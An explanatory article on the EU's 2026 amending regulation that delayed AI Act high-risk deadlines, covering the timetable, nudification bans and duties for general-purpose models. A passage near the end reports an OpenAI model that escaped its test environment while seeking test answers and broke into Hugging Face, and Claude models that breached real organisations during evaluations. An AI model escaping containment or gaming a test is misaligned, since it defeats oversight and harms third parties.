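# The European Union's 2026 delay of AI Act deadlines

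## The AI Act and its original timetable

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages up to August 2027. In July 2026, days before the first rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply, the EU postponed them. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of their role in a product.

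The European Commission, the EU body that proposes laws, presented its draft of the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then had to agree on a text. European Sources Online dates their informal deal to 9 December 2023, Parliament's formal endorsement to 13 March 2024 and the Council's to 21 May 2024.

### The groups of rules

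The Act regulates most AI according to its intended use. A company selling image recognition to sort fruit has almost no duties under the Act, but it has many if it sells much the same technique to pick faces out of a crowd. The European Commission groups the rules for AI systems into four levels of risk, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

Article 5 bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, predictive policing based solely on profiling, and scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The police may not use it to identify people remotely and in real time in public places, with some narrow exceptions.

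High-risk systems may enter the EU market only if the companies that make and use them meet a long list of duties, which the EU postponed.

Article 50 sets lighter disclosure duties. Providers must ensure that chatbot users know they are not talking to a human, and that the output of generative systems is detectable as artificial. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made it. A system can fall under Article 50 and also be high-risk.

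The Act sets no specific requirements for other AI systems, apart from a general duty on companies to attend to their staff's understanding of AI. The Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this group, but it made that estimate while preparing its proposal, before chatbots were widely used.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Providers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk carry extra duties, and the Act presumes that a model has such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The amending regulation did not change the timetable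 for any of these models. A product built on such a model, including an AI agent that acts on a user's behalf, can still be a high-risk system.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 contains two tests for high-risk status. Each has its own annex and, from the beginning, had its own deadline.

Annex I is a list of EU product laws, covering lifts, toys and medical devices among other things. Under paragraph 1 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product under one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a conformity assessment by a third party before it goes on sale. For example, software that detects a fault in a lift and halts the cabin is high-risk, because it is a safety component and EU law requires an independent body to check lifts. Software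 in the same lift that only predicts demand to shorten waiting times is not high-risk. The amending regulation made this distinction more precise in 2026. A component counts only if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property.

The annex also has two parts. The Act's duties apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, manufacturers must meet the duties only once the EU has written matching requirements into that sector's own rules.

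Annex III, to which Article 6(2) refers, lists sensitive uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. It names particular uses in each area, including five in law enforcement, and a system is high-risk only if it matches one of them. For example, software that filters job applications is high-risk because the annex lists that use under employment, even though the software is not part of a physical product.

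Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category. To qualify, a system must pose no significant risk of harm and must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a human has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A tool that only finds duplicate job applications could qualify. Profiling the applicants would rule it out, because an Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their traits from their personal data. The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale, register the system, and give the assessment to the authorities if they ask for it.

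### What the high-risk duties contain

Articles 9 to 15 set the same requirements for Annex III systems and for Annex I systems in Section A:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider must identify, reduce and keep reviewing the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout its life.
- Article 10, data: the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
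- Article 11, technical documentation: before the sale, the provider must draw up a file from which authorities can judge whether the system complies.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system must log events automatically, so that people can trace what it did and notice risky situations.
- Article 13, transparency: the system must come with instructions that tell its users how it works, what it can do and where its limits lie.
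- Article 14, human oversight: people must be able to monitor the system while it runs, and to override it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must perform reliably, withstand errors and resist attacks, to a degree that suits its purpose.

These articles set aims but leave the methods open. Article 9, as given on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand, and to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". The article gives no threshold or other number. Article 10 does not specify what counts as "sufficiently representative" data for an exam-marking system or a credit score.

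Much of the work is also organisational. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), who all have posts at Siemens, split Articles 9 to 15 wherever a "shall" or "must" began a new obligation, which gave them 87 obligations. Four raters then classified each one, and found that only a minority addressed a source of risk specific to AI. Most require a process or a document, including details such as the provider's contact information in the instructions for use. The raters were AI engineers and researchers. A count of obligations is also a poor measure of effort, since one sentence about representative data may take a company more work than a dozen about paperwork. Still, a firm cannot wait until the last month before a deadline to create a risk process that covers a product's whole life.

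The Act divides the duties between two main parties. The first, the provider, develops the system or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. Before doing so, the provider must put the system through a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against the requirements, then sign an EU declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark also used on toys and electrical goods. It must also register most Annex III systems in an EU database. The provider must run a quality management system, keep its documentation for ten years, and correct any system that does not meet the requirements. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Only biometric systems may involve a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to check products. Systems under Section A of Annex I follow the assessment procedure in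 their own product law.

The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, such as the employer with the application filter. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what that employer would have to do. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and representative. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and alert the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules.

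Public bodies face some stricter rules. They may not use an unregistered high-risk system if the Act requires it to be in the EU database. Police who run facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect must ask a judge or a comparable authority for permission within 48 hours. They do not need permission for a first identification based on objective facts tied to the offence.

### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

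Since 1985 the EU has written many of its product laws this way, setting the essential requirements in the law and leaving the detail to technical standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a formal request to one or more of the recognised European standards organisations. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. Experts on the committee draft the standard by consensus, while Commission officials attend and advise but do not write. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

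That last step gives a standard its legal effect. Under Article 40, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* reproduces, authorities must presume that a high-risk system built to such a standard meets the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Following a cited standard on data quality, for example, creates no presumption that a system meets the requirements on human oversight. The presumption can also be challenged. The European Commission describes it as a shift in the burden of proof, so that the authority has to show that the system fails, where otherwise the provider would have to show that it passes. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman overstates the effect by describing manufacturers as "automatically deemed compliant".

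CEN and CENELEC could not simply adopt existing international AI standards. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's in-house scientists, notes that these standards mostly protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the people whom AI affects. Many of them also leave out newer techniques such as generative AI. The Commission therefore requested new standards on ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment, in May 2023 and revised the request in 2025. The drafting ran late, which is one of the main reasons given in the amending regulation for the delay.

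Providers do not have to follow harmonised standards. A company may use its own methods and defend them with its own tests and documents, and the Act's duties would apply even if no standard existed. But the company must then decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, and it risks an authority later disagreeing. Compliance without standards is therefore more expensive and less certain, but still legally possible. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of the delay is about how much more expensive it is and whether that justified a postponement.

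### Entry into force, application and enforcement

Three dates matter for any duty in the Act, and news reports often confuse them. Entry into force is the day the law begins to exist, which for the AI Act was 1 August 2024, the twentieth day after its publication on 12 July. The date of application is the day a duty becomes binding. The start of enforcement powers is the day authorities can begin investigating and punishing breaches.

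The ban on reading employees' emotions became law on 1 August 2024 and bound employers from 2 February 2025, but regulators had no clear power to enforce it until August 2026. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reached this conclusion in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025), when Commission guidelines still gave 2 August 2025 as the date for enforcement and penalties. The firm argued that Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, gives an early date for the chapter on penalties but none for the authorities' investigative powers, so the general date of 2 August 2026 governs those powers. The chapter on penalties mainly obliges member states to write rules on fines, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's calendar now also gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

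Providers' duties for high-risk systems under Annex III would have been enforceable from the day they began to apply, with no one-year grace period.

### The original calendar

Article 113 set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, with exceptions for provisions that applied earlier or later. The table follows the pre-amendment version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except that the deadline for older general-purpose models comes from the Commission's answers to common questions.

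| Date | What would start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, duties on AI literacy, prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to name their authorities and adopt laws on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems; transparency duties; enforcement; at least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in each country |
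| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems; rules for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The Act staggered its deadlines so that authorities would be in place a year before they had to enforce anything. Article 6(5) also gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, six months before Annex III providers needed them. Makers of Annex I systems, whose products already go through third-party checks under other laws, had three years from the Act's entry into force to comply, instead of two.

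Under the original Article 113, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* page, Article 6(1), which covers Annex I systems, and the corresponding obligations "shall apply from 2 August 2027". The postponement therefore gave Annex I systems one more year and Annex III systems sixteen more months. Several summaries of the delay incorrectly give August 2026 as the original date for all high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* does so in its opening sentence, although it later gives the correct date for Annex I. The mistake is easy to make because recital 40, in the amending regulation's preamble, also gives 2 August 2026 as the initial date for the high-risk rules before mentioning that the two groups had different dates.

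## Which dates moved and which did not

The European Union's amending regulation kept 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general date of application but rewrote the list of exceptions in Article 113. A company therefore has to check which part of the Act contains a duty to know whether its date moved.

The exception with the largest effect covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27), which contain the tests for high-risk status, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of providers, deployers, importers and distributors. These are only about a fifth of the Act's 113 articles, but they create most of the work for companies, which is why people could describe the same change in opposite ways. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release of June 2026 announced that most of the Act's provisions would start to apply in August. A month earlier, The Decoder had run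 the headline *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*.

The table compares the original Article 113, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, with the amended version in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The sandbox and marking dates come from Articles 57 and 111.

| Rules | Old date | New date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules (Chapter III, Sections 1–3), Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
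| High-risk rules (Chapter III, Sections 1–3), Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months later |
| Marking of AI-generated content, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months later |
| Marking of AI-generated content, newer systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
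| Other transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Prohibitions on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | – | 2 December 2026 | New |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Articles 102–110, which amend other EU laws | 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 6 days earlier |

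Both new dates for high-risk systems are fixed. As Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, the regulation does not tie them to the publication of standards, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency can be a medical device under Annex I and also fall under a use listed in Annex III. The amending regulation requires such a system to go through the conformity assessment in the product law, but it does not specify which of the two dates applies. The earlier date, 2 December 2027, seems the safer reading because the system is high-risk under Article 6(2) regardless of its status as a product.

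The original deadline for the regulatory sandboxes was the day the Annex III duties were originally due to begin, which was too late to help anyone prepare. The new deadline is four months before those duties begin. That still leaves little time to test a product and then change it, unless a country opens its sandbox early.

### What stayed on the original timetable

The prohibitions that have applied since February 2025 did not move, and the maximum fine for breaching them is still €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says that every obligation the amendments do not specifically address keeps its original date. For most of the Act, that date was 2 August 2026.

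The main new duties that began in August 2026 were those in Article 50, including the disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes. Deployers of systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric traits must also inform the people exposed to them. A shop that uses cameras to read its customers' moods has therefore had to tell them since then, although the high-risk duties for the same system do not begin until December 2027.

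Article 50 also requires a label on AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer cited by The Decoder, expects the text rule to have a limited effect because it is so narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. This left companies less than two weeks to study them before the duties began.

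The AI literacy duty kept its date but became weaker. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they have had to take measures that support the development of their staff's AI literacy, and Article 4 now explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. A company that offers suitable training probably complies even if some employees learn little from it. The old wording only required best efforts, so the difference may be small in practice.

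### High-risk provisions outside the postponed sections

Some rules on high-risk systems are outside Sections 1 to 3, and the amending regulation gave them no new date. Section 5 of the same chapter sets the procedures for conformity assessment, the EU declaration of conformity, CE marking and registration in the EU database. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after the sale, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, such as a death. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on an Annex III system for a decision that significantly affects them.

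On a literal reading, all of these obligations have applied since 2 August 2026. For Annex I systems, that is a year earlier than under the original text, which postponed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation" to August 2027, wherever they appeared in the Act. The new text names only the three sections.

However, these provisions have very little effect on their own. They presuppose high-risk systems, and no system has that legal status yet because Article 6 in Section 1, which confers it, does not yet apply. Some of the provisions also depend on Section 2. For example, a conformity assessment has nothing to check a system against until the requirements in that section apply.

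Two other parts of the amending regulation support this view. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III date, to publish its guidance on plans for monitoring systems after the sale. That deadline would make little sense if providers had needed such plans since August 2026.

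Articles 73 and 86 are the hardest to dismiss, because a company could report an incident or explain a decision without having met any of the postponed requirements. Even so, a rejected job applicant seems to have only a weak argument that Article 86 already applies. The applicant could point out that the article covers systems listed in Annex III, that the annex was not postponed, and that it lists software for filtering applications. But Article 86 refers to a *high-risk* system listed in Annex III, and the annex makes a system high-risk only through Article 6(2). The regulation does not expressly rule the argument out, though, and lawmakers could have avoided the question by naming both articles in the new exception.

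Other high-risk provisions already have an effect because they give authorities tasks or give companies permissions. Section 4 has applied since August 2025, so countries can already designate notified bodies, which check products. Article 40 allows the Commission to cite harmonised standards before anyone has to comply with the requirements they cover.

The new exception also does not cover Article 6(5), on the Commission's guidelines about which systems are high-risk. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, more than three months after its deadline, and had not adopted the final version by 20 November, when Legal 500 published its note. The amending regulation sets a deadline of August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the Act's requirements fit together with product law. The Future of Privacy Forum mistakenly gives that date for the high-risk guidelines.

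Lawmakers also moved one permission out of the postponed block. The original Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Because it was in Section 2, it would not have applied until December 2027. The amending regulation deleted Article 10(5) and put the permission in a new Article 4a, in Chapter I, so that providers can use it while they prepare for the postponed requirements. It also extended the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, under the same safeguards.

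### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that they can be detected as AI-generated. The mark may be invisible to the viewer, unlike the disclosure that a deepfake's publisher must make.

The duty to mark AI-generated output, in Article 50(2), is the only one in Article 50 for which the EU allowed extra time. The new Article 111(4) gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply, but only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. A company that launched an image generator on 3 August 2026 had to mark its output from the first day. The Future of Privacy Forum at one point describes the whole of Article 50(2) as postponed, although it later limits the delay to certain existing systems.

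The grace period runs for four months, from 2 August to 2 December 2026, and recital 38 of the amending regulation gives the same length. Many summaries also get this wrong. According to Matheson's *EU legislators reach agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation*, the Commission had wanted six months, and Parliament and the Council settled on less. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the Council's press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, gives the 2 December deadline but says the period was cut from six months to three. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, also reported three months.

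The grace period has ended, and the duty now covers both old and new generators. A provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

### The two new prohibitions

Two additions to the list of banned practices in Article 5 began to apply on 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other concerns systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

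Lawmakers added them in response to "nudification" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Euronews (2026) reported in May that people had downloaded deepfake pornography apps more than 705 million times worldwide. It also reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had generated millions of sexually explicit images of women and children without consent.

Existing EU law covered only part of the problem. The AI Act already required people to disclose deepfakes, but a label does not help the person in the picture. The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines, so it did not cover a separate website or app whose only function is to undress people in images. It did allow the Commission to open an investigation of X, the social network into which Grok is built, in January 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate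 AI nudification but key challenges remain*. Michael McNamara, one of the members of Parliament who led the negotiations, told Euronews (2026) that there was a perceived "lacuna in the law" and that the amending regulation was an opportunity to address it.

The Commission identified the same gap in its first review of the Act's prohibitions, published on 22 May 2026. The negotiators had agreed on the ban two weeks earlier, so the review cannot have prompted it.

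**The test for providers.** A provider may not place a system on the market if generating such material is its intended purpose. This covers the typical nudification app. A system with some other purpose is also illegal if it meets both of the following conditions:

- The prohibited output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or functions, and a user can obtain it without significant technical modification.
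- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this output and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

Suppose a general image generator blocks the request "undress this woman" but produces the image whenever the user rephrases it slightly. The provider is probably in breach, because the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguard does not reliably prevent it. If a user has to retrain the model to get the image, the provider has a much better defence, because retraining looks like a significant technical modification.

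Recital 12 lists measures that could count as safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This standard will become stricter as safeguards improve, so a filter that was adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028. The recital's acceptance of a sufficient reduction is in tension with Article 5, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output.

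A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of generating the prohibited material. An advertising agency that makes product pictures with a poorly protected generator does not break the law, even if it produces prohibited material by accident. The generator's provider may still be in breach. An agency that deliberately gets around the safeguards of a lawful system is in breach.

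The ban on AI "nudification" apps mainly restricts supply. Its test for use refers to deployers, and under the Act a person who uses AI for private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. A teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate may commit a crime under national law, but does not appear to breach the AI Act. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* describes the ban more broadly than the regulation does, as one that stops anyone in the EU from using such systems.

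The prohibition on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, so it does not apply to cartoons or invented people. Virtual fitting rooms that do not expose intimate parts remain legal, as do medical simulations with the patient's consent. Editing an existing intimate picture, such as brightening it, is also permitted if the change does not expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity shown. A provider may still sell a system intended for explicit images of consenting adults, but must build in a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

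The person's consent is irrelevant for child sexual abuse material. The only exception is for people acting lawfully under national law, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system's safeguards work.

### Enforcement since 2 December 2026

National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the new bans. Broadly, the AI Office handles generators built into very large platforms, and national authorities handle stand-alone undressing sites. Victims and organisations can complain to either or go directly to court.

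The Commission took its first reported step under the Digital Services Act. On 2 December it sent requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they keep nudification apps off their services. The Commission was asking about the routes by which users find the apps, and did not accuse any provider of breaking the AI Act. On the same day it published draft guidelines on the bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore have to meet the test for safeguards before the Commission publishes its final explanation of it.

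NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone. Together the ten had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Austrian Green politician Lena Schilling compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

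Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research. Its first-day count shows that very few operators left because of the ban alone, although they had known the date since July. It was taken too early to establish whether authorities will act in the following weeks.

Earlier signs also suggested that enforcement would start slowly. In June, a national communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not yet fully defined the practical arrangements, including how national authorities and the AI Office would divide the work (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*).

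### An employer with a CV-ranking tool and a chatbot

A private employer might buy two AI tools from outside vendors. One ranks job applicants' CVs, and the other is a chatbot that answers customers' questions on the company's website. Both tools were on the market before August 2026.

In December 2026 the AI Act requires very little of the CV tool's vendor or the employer using it. The tool is high-risk because it falls under Annex III and profiles people, which rules out the exemption in Article 6(3). Having a recruiter check every ranking would not change this, because the Commission's draft guidelines, as Legal 500 summarises them, treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not a reason to exempt them. But the high-risk obligations do not apply yet, so the vendor may sell the tool without a conformity assessment, and the Act does not yet oblige the employer to keep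 logs or tell applicants that software ranked them. The employer must support its recruiters' AI literacy and may not add a feature that reads applicants' emotions in video interviews. EU data protection and equality law also apply.

The duties that apply to the chatbot, by contrast, are already in force. It must be clear to customers that they are talking to an AI system, and since 2 December 2026 the text it generates has had to carry a machine-readable mark. The provider, normally the vendor, is responsible for both. If the employer had the chatbot built and runs it under its own name, the employer is the provider.

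The rules for CV tools will change in December 2027, but the chatbot's will not. From 2 December 2027, a vendor must complete the conformity assessment, attach the CE marking and register a new ranking tool before launching it. An employer that buys the tool must oversee it, keep its logs, and inform applicants and its own workers' representatives. An applicant rejected on the basis of the ranking can ask the employer for an explanation under Article 86.

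The employer's existing CV tool may be exempt from all these requirements under Article 111(2), which covers systems already on the market. But if the employer started using the chatbot to rank applicants after 2 December 2027, that would change the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Under Article 25, the employer would then become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties its vendors would otherwise have.

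## The rules for the most powerful AI models, which kept their dates

The vendor of a CV-ranking tool or a customer chatbot often builds its product on a language model that another company trained. Chapter V of the AI Act separately regulates the model's developer as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The developer's duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The EU kept both dates when it postponed the vendor's duties for high-risk AI systems.

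### The threshold for systemic risk

Under European Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train it, according to the Commission's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act presumes that such a model also poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many.

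A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold.

Computing power is only a stand-in for capability. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. The Commission can decide on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. It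 must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results and the number of business users. A developer that trains a very capable model with relatively little computing power can therefore still fall under the rules, but someone has to show that the model is capable enough.

The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on a model. The effect on the market may come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

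Developers can work out how much computing a model will use before training ends, which makes a computing threshold practical. The full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after its release, according to a recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. But any fixed threshold goes out of date. Better training methods produce the same capability from fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it because more companies cross it, including some well behind the leaders. Article 51 requires the European Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, and the Commission describes it as "currently under review".

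A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model's particular characteristics mean the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the criteria. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, as Taylor Wessing explains.

### What the providers of these models must do

The basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data apply to all general-purpose models, with one concession for open-source developers. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer that publishes its model's parameters under a free licence does not have to write the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. The concession does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers have these further duties under Article 55:

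- Evaluation: the provider must test the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art.
- Adversarial testing: testers must try to make the model behave dangerously, for example by getting around its refusals, and the provider must document what they find.
- Risk mitigation: the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its sale or its use.
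- Incident reporting: the provider must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- Cybersecurity: the provider must protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it, for example against the theft of its parameters.

In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission gives examples of the risks, including cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, AI escaping human control, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

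Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of when these duties begin. An OpenAI model looking for the answers to a test escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes both cases. The companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

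Article 2(8) of the *EU AI Act*, as reproduced by AGORA, exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies, since both incidents happened during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

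Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, which favours the Commission. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market, so Article 55 may not apply to an unreleased model. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that phrase as testing a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accidental escape onto the internet. Much therefore depends on whether each model was already on the market when the incident happened.

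The AI Act's rules can apply to a model even if its developer doesn't sell access to it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as marketed once its developer builds it into its own system and offers that system. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can also cover a model used in internal processes, if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights in the EU.

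### The Code of Practice and its legal weight

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or what counts as "undue delay." The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

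A company that signs the safety chapter commits to a written framework for how it will measure risks and which levels it will accept. It sends the AI Office a report on each model's risks at about the time of release, and in most cases it must also let independent outsiders evaluate the model. If the company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it must report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a cybersecurity breach within five. The five-day deadline is a useful addition because the Act defines a serious incident by harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and does not mention hacking.

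The Code is voluntary. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Article 55(2), in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires a provider that does not sign to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

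The Code carries less weight than a harmonised standard, because only the standard shifts the burden of proof to the authority. Recital 41 of the amending regulation states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The original Act allowed the Commission to formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The European Union removed that power in 2026, and the Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Article 53 still refers to an "approved code of practice", which appears to be left over from the old procedure. A signatory knows what the AI Office will check, but the Office can still find that the signatory has broken the law.

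In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell criticise the system for relying on trust. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results. The criticism also applies to the threshold, since developers count the operations themselves.

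### The Commission's powers over a model

The AI Office usually begins by discussing open questions informally with the provider, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission held these dialogues in the first year of the rules and describes them as its "first tool of choice". According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), they continue now that the Office has formal powers, which it can use if a dialogue does not settle its concerns.

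Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation a provider has to keep and any other information needed to judge compliance, and the provider must answer. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines.

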